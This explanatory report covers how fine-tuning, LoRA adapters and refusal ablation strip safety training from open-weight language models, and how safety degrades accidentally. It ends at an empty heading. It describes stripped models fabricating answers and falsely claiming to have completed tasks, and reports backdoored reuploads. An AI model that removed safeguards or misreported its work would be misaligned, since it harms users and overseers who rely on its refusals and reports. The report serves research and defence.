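# Unauthorized Third-Party Modification of Deployed AI Models: How Trained-In Values Are Removed and Which Defenses Work

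## What is an unauthorized modification, and why does it bear on alignment?

A large language model's behavior comes almost entirely from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers usually train chat models in two stages, first on an enormous body of text and then to be helpful, refuse certain requests, and follow the company's policies. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can change them, and so change how the model behaves. An unauthorized modification is a change made by someone other than the developer, either against the developer's intentions or without the knowledge of the people who rely on the model.

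Unauthorized modification is partly a computer security problem and partly a problem of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims and values people intend for them. How much of the problem falls under alignment is debatable.

### One model, two copies

Suppose a company builds a chat model that declines to help plan a burglary and answers medical questions with care. The part of training that produced this behavior is called safety training, and it usually follows an acceptable use policy, the developer's written list of forbidden uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes OpenAI's account of training GPT-4 to refuse requests for illicit advice, and notes that many developers describe training on human ratings as a way to keep a model's output within their policies. The company saves the finished model as a checkpoint, a file or set of files that holds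 the weights.

The developer can now keep the checkpoint on its own servers and let customers send text to it (a hosted model), or publish it for anyone to download, run and change (an open-weight model). Developers usually publish models on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the consequences of this choice with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. According to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer's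 ability to withdraw a model or improve its safeguards is "lost permanently" once the weights are published.

Suppose the company publishes the model's weights, and a user who finds the refusals a nuisance gets a copy. She might be a novelist, a security tester or a criminal. She can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, or by refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly without training. She can also download a stripped model, one whose refusals somebody else has already removed. In each case, she knows that the model she is using has been modified.

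A stranger downloads another copy, alters it, and uploads it again under a name very similar to the company's. The alteration might remove the model's refusals, bias its advice toward certain products, or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A small accounting firm downloads this copy and uses it, believing it is the company's model.

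The accounting firm's mistake is easy to make because the operations involved are routine. People fine-tune models for law or for Portuguese. They make adapters, which are small sets of weights that change a model's behavior when loaded with it. They merge models by combining their weights, and they quantize them by storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Then they upload the results, and others modify those. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that in this cycle "attribution and accountability thin out at every step".

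### What "unauthorized" means

"Unauthorized" can mean that the license forbids a change, that the developer did not intend it, or that the deployer (whoever puts the model to use) does not know about it. A modification can be unauthorized in any one of these senses without being unauthorized in the others.

Some licenses forbid removing a model's safeguards. Meta's use policy for its Llama 4 models bars any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", and its policy for another model, Chameleon, has nearly the same clause. Meta does let developers fine-tune Llama for additional languages if they comply with the license and the use policy, so a user may train Llama 4 on Swahili but may not train away its refusals. Because the clause says "intentionally", it seems not to cover someone who damages the safeguards by mistake.

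Several of the strongest open-weight models come with no such clause. The *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets anyone use, copy and modify the model "without restriction". Moonshot's only addition to the standard text, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". Its successor, Kimi K3, also has a modified MIT license, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that users may modify and fine-tune it. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, chose an MIT license for GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

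Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found permissive licenses on 61.4% of them (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). Only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy in their model cards, the documentation pages that accompany models on a hub. Someone who removes the trained-in values from a permissively licensed model generally doesn't violate its license, though what they do with the model afterwards may well be a crime.

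This does not mean that the developer wanted the refusals removed. Alibaba's Qwen models make up about a fifth of the 500, and nearly all of them carry the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy for Qwen, which the model cards do not mention. Chae and colleagues think that the Apache license does not allow restrictions on use, so Alibaba has preferences about how people use its models but probably has little legal means of enforcing them.

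Whether the deployer knows about a modification is also separate from whether the license permits it. The stranger in the example may have had every right to alter the model, but that does not help the accounting firm. Because licenses are a poor guide to harm, a wider definition of "unauthorized" is more useful for safety. It covers any modification that undoes values the developer deliberately trained in, or that the deployer does not know about, whatever the license permits.

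### The knowing user, the unknowing user and the accident

Users who know that a model has been altered choose it for that reason. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) spoke to the developer of a tool that removes safety training, who calls such training "censorship" and says that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". Some uploaders advertise their altered models for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker points out that missing safeguards alone do not show that anyone built a model for that purpose.

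A user who does not know that a model has been altered takes it for the original. Casper and colleagues trace the danger to the supply chain. An open-weight model often passes through many parties, in several jurisdictions, before it reaches its users, and any one of those parties can add a harmful behavior.

A well-meaning developer can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Suppose the accounting firm had found the true original and fine-tuned it on tax questions. The data would contain nothing harmful, but the model might still become more likely to comply with harmful requests. *SafeGene* (2026) compared models from five families before and after ordinary task training. The average attack success rate, the share of attempts to get harmful output that succeed, rose from 32.21% to 39.91%. *NeST* (2026) found a rise from 44.5% to 53.8% across ten fine-tuned models. The original models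 were therefore already vulnerable, and the increases were fairly similar, though both papers propose a repair, which gave the researchers some reason to look for damage. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes that organizations may take fine-tuned models from public hubs and reuse them without repeating the original safety training, so later deployers may unknowingly use a model that another developer weakened by accident.

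Researchers often sort these cases differently. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), a test suite for how well safeguards survive changes to a model, distinguishes accidental from malicious tampering by the modifier's intent. That works for measuring what a change does to a model, but it groups the novelist who strips a copy for her own use with the stranger who deceives a firm, because both set out to make the model unrestricted. What the user knows matters more for choosing a defense. A check that shows a file has been altered would protect the accounting firm but make no difference to a novelist who went looking for an altered file.

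An unauthorized modification differs from a jailbreak prompt, which is text that gets a model to break its rules. A jailbreak prompt doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation begins with the safeguards intact. A change to the weights affects every conversation and every user, including users who type nothing unusual. Casper and colleagues observe that open and hosted models are both vulnerable to jailbreak prompts, and that open weights add the threat of tampering. A jailbreak patch is a hybrid that changes the weights or accompanying files so that the model acts as if it had already been given a jailbreak prompt. It counts as a modification because the change is copied along with the files.

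Malware is also related to unauthorized modification but distinct from it. OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository* describes a fake model that claimed to come from the genetic-testing company 23andMe. Users downloaded it thousands of times before anyone noticed that it contained code to search for passwords to Amazon's cloud service. Such code attacks the computer but doesn't change the model's values. A scanner for malicious code might detect it, whereas altered weights may contain no code, only different numbers.

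### Is this an alignment problem?

A skeptic can object that unauthorized modification is not an alignment problem, because the company aligned its model and someone else then broke it. If that person wants help with a crime, the problem is misuse. If they deceive an accounting firm, it is fraud and a lapse in security. On this view, the tampering doesn't show that the company aligned its model badly.

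The usual way of classifying safeguards partly supports the skeptic. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) divides the goals of technical safeguards into preventing misuse and preventing malfunction, and it lists training a model to refuse dangerous requests as an example of preventing misuse. By that classification, a model whose refusal training has been removed has lost a protection against misuse but otherwise works properly.

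The objection leaves out the fact that no model exists apart from its weights. Let *f*(*x*; *w*) be the model's output, where *x* is the input and *w* the weights. Safety evaluators test many inputs *x* and find the outputs acceptable. Someone then deploys *f*(*x*; *w*′), with altered weights *w*′. The evaluators' finding about *w* applies to *w*′ only if the alteration does not affect the behavior they tested. Refusal ablation is designed to change that behavior. Fine-tuning on tax questions tends to change it somewhat, going by the figures above, even though one might plausibly expect it not to. Quantization plausibly leaves the behavior unchanged, but only testing can show whether it has. A small difference between *w* and *w*′ is little reassurance, since small and cheap changes can undo safety training.

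Toh and Jain point out that a model that passed its evaluation may have derivatives that would have failed, and that no mechanism ensures anyone evaluates them before use. Chae and colleagues apply the same caution in their template for safety documentation, which limits its claims to "this specific release and checkpoint". Yet Hossain and colleagues complain that evaluators often test only the original model and so overestimate how well safeguards hold up.

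In the accidental cases, the average attack success rate moved by less than ten points, so a deployer who knew only the original model's score would have been wrong by a modest amount, at least on average. Toh and Jain's conclusion that an evaluation of the original "says little about its derivatives" is therefore too sweeping. But the original's refusal score is worthless as a guide when someone has deliberately removed the refusals. Some originals also have weak safeguards even before modification. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

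The accident is the clearest alignment failure of the three. The model no longer behaves as anyone involved wanted, even though nobody misused it or broke into anything. Narrow training can also affect behavior well outside its subject. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice about entirely different topics.

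Both descriptions are true when the user doesn't know the model was altered. The altered model reached the firm's computers through deception, so the remedies for deception, such as checking where a file came from, are the right ones to try. But the firm now has a system that acts on aims neither the firm nor the original developer chose, and a scan for malicious code would not reveal this.

The skeptic is mostly right about users who know their model has been stripped. The stripped model does what they ask, more readily than the original did. It departs from the developer's values, and perhaps from the interests of people the user may harm, but hardly from the user's wishes. Whether it is misaligned depends on whose intentions count, and someone who regards refusals as censorship will disagree with the developer about that. If the user commits a crime with the model, that is misuse. The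 skeptic's case is weaker when the user did not do the stripping. Someone who downloads a stripped model from a stranger knows that the refusals are gone, but has to trust the stranger about what else changed. If the file also contains a backdoor, that person knows no more about it than the accounting firm does.

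## Why can a small change to the weights undo safety training?

### Fine-tuning on ten examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues took two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and trained each a little further on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI forbid, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Before the extra training, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 0.3% of Llama's got the worst grade. After training on ten examples, the figures were 88.8% and 50.0%. Training on a hundred examples raised Llama's figure to 80.0% and left GPT-3.5 Turbo's about the same. The ten-example run on OpenAI's fine-tuning service cost less than $0.20.

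The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models cannot simply have memorized what to say. They had become more compliant in general. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, infers that this kind of fine-tuning removes the guardrails from bad behavior the model already had, rather than adding new bad behavior. That seems right, because ten examples are too few to teach a model much about committing crimes but can still shift it toward a way of answering that it already has.

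Both models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. Later researchers got similar results on larger models, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these results. Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion weights, and the share of unsafe instructions the models refused fell from 100% to about 1%. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. Bowen and colleagues found that a small percentage of harmful examples does damage even when the rest of the training set is harmless.

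Hosted models may have become harder to alter this way. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on harmless data through OpenAI's service in 2025, the model gave fewer harmful answers than before, and they suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model faces no such safeguards.

### Adapters

Lermen and Rogers-Smith used an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft to reduce the computing resources that fine-tuning needs (*LoRA*, 2021).

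Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each matrix multiplies a list of numbers from the previous step of the computation and passes the result on. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in every matrix. LoRA leaves the original matrix *W* alone, trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and adds their product:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. In an adapter of rank 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each has 32,768 entries, so the adapter has 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many as *W*.

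The product *BA* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so this small file can shift every entry of *W*. The adapter is small because all the shifts have to be combinations of eight patterns. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task takes only a few such patterns. For GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even for matrices with a full rank of 12,288.

An adapted copy of GPT-3 took up 350 gigabytes when Hu and colleagues saved all its weights, but the adapter alone took up 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred customized versions would take about 354 gigabytes (one copy of the model plus a hundred adapters) instead of 35 terabytes. Training an adapter also needed less than a third of the memory required to train all the weights.

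Because an adapter works by addition, a user can also swap adapters by subtracting one and adding another, or combine two by adding both to the same matrix, although the two behaviors may not combine well. A user can also merge the adapter permanently by storing *W*′ in place of *W*. The merged matrix has the same dimensions as the original and runs at the same speed, so the accounting firm that downloads a merged checkpoint could not tell from its size that it had been modified. The firm also could not undo the change by subtraction unless it had *B* and *A*, or the original *W*.

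Nothing in this arithmetic is specific to safety. An adapter that removes refusals has the same form as one that improves a model's Portuguese.

### Refusal ablation

Refusal ablation can do without training because it relies on a discovery about how chat models represent refusal internally.

While a model processes a request, each stage of the computation produces a list of several thousand numbers called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, where a direction is a particular mix of the numbers changing together. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, and in each they found one direction that largely controls refusal. Erasing it made the models answer harmful requests they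 had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when the direction was added to Google's Gemma and the model was asked for three health benefits of yoga, it declined, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Removing a direction means setting a point's position along it to zero while leaving its position in all the perpendicular directions unchanged. A flat map does this to altitude while keeping latitude and longitude. The model can then no longer represent whatever the missing direction stood for. Arditi and colleagues did this temporarily, while a model was running, and permanently, by editing the weights so that no part of the model produces activity along that direction. They showed that the two methods are mathematically equivalent. The permanent edit requires no examples of harmful answers and is small even compared with adapters.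 The change to each matrix has rank one, so for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix above, 8,192 numbers are enough to describe it, about 0.05% of the number of entries in the matrix.

The edit's success varied with the model and its system prompt. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2%. The edited Llama-2 7B did so for 22.6% with the system prompt Meta supplied and 79.9% without it. The prompt therefore prevented many harmful answers even after the direction was removed, but anyone who holds the weights can leave the prompt out.

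Later work has also complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or that it wrongly declines, including requests for help with crime, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these sets were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart, and some were nearly perpendicular. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests. Yet strengthening any of the directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more of everything, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

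*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites two further corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Removing one direction is still enough to switch off most safety refusals, as Arditi and colleagues found, even if the mechanism is more complicated than they first described.

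### Accidental loss

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on popular question-and-answer datasets that had no harmful purpose. This still weakened the models' refusals, though less than the deliberate attacks did.

Later measurements of how much safety is lost vary widely. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that safety collapsed after training on only 100 harmless examples, whereas *SafeGene* and *NeST* found that attack success rose by less than ten points on average. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that the same data can weaken one model and barely affect another. Some harmless training even makes a model safer, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the share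 of harmful requests that got a harmful answer before and after training. The studies used different questions and automated judges, so figures are not directly comparable across studies.

| Study | Model | Harmless training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7b-Chat | General instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |
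| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summarizing dialogues | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B | Summarizing dialogues | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 general instructions, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 general instructions, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics, adapter | 5.1% | 6.9% |
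| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen-3-4B | School mathematics, adapter | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers trained the models. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, training on 100 examples ruined the model's refusals when every weight could change, but the same examples did no measurable harm through an adapter. The protection weakened with more data, and after 5,000 examples the adapted Llama gave harmful answers to 44.8% of requests. Full retraining also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge exam by nearly 14 points. A developer who checked the model's abilities would probably have noticed and started again, so 75.4% is better read as a possible result than a typical one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues similarly complain that researchers across the field often choose their training settings arbitrarily, whereas a practitioner picks the version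 that does best at the intended task.

Chance also affects how harmful a model becomes after further training. Fraser and colleagues trained the same small Llama model on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, one version complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. Chance does not explain the overall increase in harmfulness, which occurred in every combination of open-weight model and data they tried. But it could easily make one repair method look better than another.

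The automated judge may also be wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, and its rate of harmful answers apparently rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. When they read the answers, they found that many were incoherent, often a single letter, because the model had learned to answer everything as if it were a multiple-choice question. The judge had marked many of these as unsafe. The choice of test questions also affected the results. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another.

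The accounting firm would therefore have to test its own fine-tuned copy, and read some of the answers.

### Why harmless training reaches the refusals at all

It is surprising that training a model on mathematics affects its refusals at all, because refusal seems to depend on relatively few combinations of the model's billions of weights. If *d* of the *n* directions in weight space matter for safety, a random change to the weights puts only about *d*/*n* of its squared length into those directions. With *n* in the billions and *d* small, that fraction is close to zero.

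One explanation is that some harmless training examples push the weights the same way harmful examples would. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety. After training on these, one version of Llama gave harmful answers to 54.2% of harmful requests, compared with 83.0% after training on randomly chosen examples. The choice of examples clearly matters, but the model lost most of its safeguards even with the selected ones.

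Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account in which the trouble comes from the path of training. Even if the first step avoids the safety-sensitive directions, the curvature of the training objective can bend later steps toward them. Under their assumptions, drift into the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as γ*t*², where *t* is training time and γ measures how strongly the new task is coupled to safety. The harm grows with the square of the drift, multiplied by a sensitivity λ, which gives a loss of at least the order of

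λ(γ*t*²)² = λγ²*t*⁴

Doubling the training time would then multiply this minimum loss by 16. The result applies only early in training, and its simplest version assumes that the original model meets its safety goals perfectly.

Some measurements fit this explanation. Guo and colleagues estimated how strongly a model's answers respond to small changes in its weights, and found that the most sensitive directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals but only 27% for science questions. Some adapters protect at 100 examples but fail at 5,000, which also looks like the effect of drift building up. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally saw safety worsen in the first one or two passes through the data and then improve, which a theory of early training does not explain. Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery in their open-weight models.

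Fraser and colleagues kept the training questions but replaced the human-written answers with answers the model itself had produced, and most of the damage disappeared. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from training the model on text it would not have written, rather than from fine-tuning itself.

### Does safety training act mainly on the first words?

A popular explanation for all this fragility is that safety training is shallow in a literal sense, because it mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Qi and colleagues made the case for it in their 2024 paper. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If *x* is a harmful request and *h* a harmful answer with tokens *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, then

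P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(*h*₂, *h*₃, … | *x*, *h*₁)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by making only its first token very unlikely. If something gets the model past that token, it may continue as readily as a model with no safety training.

Ordinary training methods put little pressure on the model to change its behavior beyond the opening of a reply. People who write example answers do not write half of a harmful reply and then refuse. In training on ratings, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces few harmful continuations, so it is rarely penalized for them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument, in which standard methods leave the model's predictions for later tokens close to what they were before safety training.

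The experiments support this account well. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests. Qi and colleagues then started the answers of a Llama-2 model without safety training with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also compared the models with and without safety training on harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each token position. This is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities the two models assign. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

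Harmful fine-tuning also changed the first few tokens of Llama's answers most. After six updates to the weights, the rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the first five tokens, the rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is strong evidence that the opening matters, because the researchers intervened on it directly. The penalty works as a defense only if the person doing the fine-tuning agrees to use it, and someone trying to remove the refusals would not.

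If shallowness were the whole explanation, deeper safety training should resist fine-tuning much better than it does. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2 to return to refusing even after a harmful beginning. When an attacker supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 4.5%, down from 57.0% for the original model. The new version also held up better under harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break it, though in several cases with a lower success rate than for the original. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another training method that suppresses unsafe text well into an answer, with 2.7 times the usual effect between tokens 20 and 100. Shallowness is therefore a result of common training methods and can be avoided. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a model with equally strong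 safeguards at every depth that lost them to fine-tuning as quickly as a model with shallow ones.

### Does safety training suppress knowledge without deleting it?

The other common explanation is that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place and adds a mechanism that steers the model away from using it, so a small change to that mechanism is enough to let the model use the knowledge again. Both explanations could be true, since the mechanism could act mainly on the first words of a response.

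Refusal ablation is the best evidence that harmful knowledge survives safety training. The edit removes one direction and teaches the model nothing, so any detailed answer the model then gives must draw on what it already knew. The ten-example experiments also support this. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a theoretical reason from Ji and colleagues, who argue that the less data a stage of training used, the more easily later training undoes it. Safety training uses far less data than pretraining, so further training tends to move the model back toward what it learned in pretraining.

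Guo and colleagues think the safety mechanism itself largely survives fine-tuning, though this is less certain. In a Llama model whose refusals had collapsed after harmless training, they could still detect a signal favoring refusal. It grew as the computation went on, but a signal favoring compliance grew faster and outweighed it. After a collapse caused by 100 training examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. After 5,000 training examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without any further training, starting the answer with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.12% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.85% in another.

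Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Qi and colleagues got a similar drop from a refusal phrase in a model that had never had safety training, so the drop doesn't show that anything learned in safety training remains. Guo and colleagues also copied the internal state of the intact model into the damaged one and recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But they copied the state at the very end of the computation, where it nearly determines the next word by itself, so a high number was to be expected. The quick repair with ten examples is more persuasive, but settling the question would require a comparison with a model that never learned to refuse. If ten examples taught that model equally well, the repair would be new learning rather than recovery.

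Studies of other kinds of attack provide independent evidence that some of the mechanism survives. Zhao and colleagues, whose work *Minionese* cites, found that a model can still internally represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak prompt has stopped it from refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this representation becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, provided researchers look for it at certain marker tokens and not in the text of the answer.

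Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the largest that Arditi and colleagues tested had 72 billion. Kimi K3 has roughly three trillion. Guo and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the same mechanism exists in much larger models, or in models that learned their safeguards by different methods. The suppression account would be in doubt if a model of Kimi K3's size, with its safeguards removed, complied with requests but lacked the knowledge to answer them, in subjects that its developer had covered in the first stage of training and relied on safety training to control.

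## What does a model keep and lose when its safeguards are removed?

The developer who told Stokel-Walker that removing safety training turns a model into an "answering machine" made two claims. The first is that the stripped model is as capable as the original. The second is that its behavior changes only in that it answers everything, without gaining new leanings or aims. Researchers have tested the first claim far more often than the second.

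### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, put a number on how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone strips it. They measure a model's accuracy *A* on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and its compliance *C*, the share of openly dangerous requests it answers. The product *AC* is their estimate of how dangerous the model is in practice. The safety gap is the product after stripping (marked with primes) minus the product before:

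gap = *A*′*C*′ − *AC*

In an example with invented numbers, a small model answers 60% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, so its score is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. Stripping its safeguards doesn't change its knowledge but raises compliance to 80%, for a score of 0.48 and a gap of 0.45. A larger model answers 80% correctly and has the same compliance rates as the small one before and after stripping. Its score rises from 0.04 to 0.64, a gap of 0.60, even though the two models look almost equally safe as released.

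Dombrowski and colleagues found much the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3 family. The table shows their biology results for models they fine-tuned to comply. The products are calculated from their rounded figures, and sizes are in billions of weights.

| Llama model | As released (*A* × *C*) | Stripped (*A*′ × *C*′) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.57 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 0.66 × 0.03 = 0.02 | 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47 | 0.45 |
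| 8B | 0.73 × 0.00 = 0.00 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70B | 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15 | 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03 | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 | 0.65 |

The gap doubled from the smallest model to the largest. Greater knowledge and greater compliance after stripping each account for about half of the growth. The gap dipped at 70B because the released model already complied with 18% of the requests, so its safeguards were blocking less. The dip does not mean that the stripped 70B model was safer than the 8B one. A developer could therefore shrink the gap by releasing a model with worse safeguards. In an extreme case, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model complied with 74% of the biology requests as released and only 51% after the harmful fine-tuning, which gives a negative gap. The score after stripping is therefore a better guide to danger than the gap.

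Even that score is rough. A model that knew nothing but always complied would still score 0.25 by guessing at random on four-option questions. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that their exam questions are themselves harmless. If a model is worse at giving real help with an attack than at passing an exam, the score overstates the danger. They tested only two model families, both now old.

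### The cost in ability and truthfulness

Removing the safeguards barely changed the exam scores in the table, but it lowered the quality of the models' writing. Dombrowski and colleagues had another model rate answers to harmless trivia questions. The 8B Llama's quality score fell from 0.93 to 0.70 after the harmful fine-tuning, but only to 0.92 after refusal ablation. Fine-tuning lowered the 405B model's score less, from 0.97 to 0.92.

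*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared the same two methods on six models with 4 to 14 billion weights. Three were ordinary chat models and three were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. On seven tests of common sense, knowledge and instruction following, the fine-tuned versions lost an average of 13.4% of the original score and the ablated versions lost 2.2%. Llama-3.1-8B lost the most on instruction following, where fine-tuning cut its score from 79.9 to 30.9 and ablation left it at 80.3. When the models summarized long conversations, the share of summaries with factual errors rose by an average of 41.2 points after fine-tuning and fell by 1.7 points after ablation.

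Ablation did not always lower a model's scores less than fine-tuning did. Two of the reasoning models lost more than 5% of their scores when ablated. One of those, a version of Qwen3-4B, lost only 2.8% when fine-tuned, and ablation barely reduced its refusals of harmful requests, from 81.2% to 70.6%. In general, though, an ablated model keeps more of the abilities a criminal could use. Halloran found that the ablated version of each model gave more help with cyberattacks than the fine-tuned version, in some cases by a fraction of a point and in one by more than 20 points.

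*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) added a third method, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a second model rewards the harmful ones. Fine-tuning cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics from 76.9 to 2.4 and its score on programming from 68.3 to zero, while the other two methods left both scores within two points of the original. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they had to train the fine-tuned model for longer to make it as compliant as the others, which may explain part of the damage.

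The reinforcement-learning models had a different fault, which ordinary tests would miss. When asked about things that do not exist, the original Llama made up an answer 16.0% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the version whose safeguards were removed by reinforcement learning and 12.5% for the ablated version. Some models also claimed to have completed tasks they had no means of doing. Rewarding the models for complying with harmful requests apparently taught them to go along with impossible ones too.

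Refusal ablation does very little harm to a model's general knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for six models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Four scores rose slightly after ablation, and the largest fall was 2.1 points.

Truthfulness is the exception. TruthfulQA consists of questions that have a popular but false answer, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Arditi and colleagues found that scores fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points in four models with up to 72 billion weights. Kabir and Tiganj found drops of 2.7 and 4.2 points, and in Halloran's experiment the rate of false answers rose in all six ablated models, by 3.6 points on average. The loss is small but too consistent to be chance. One plausible reason is that a truthful answer to such a question often contradicts the person asking, and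 the direction for refusing requests also contributes to a model's general tendency to say no.

### Emergent misalignment

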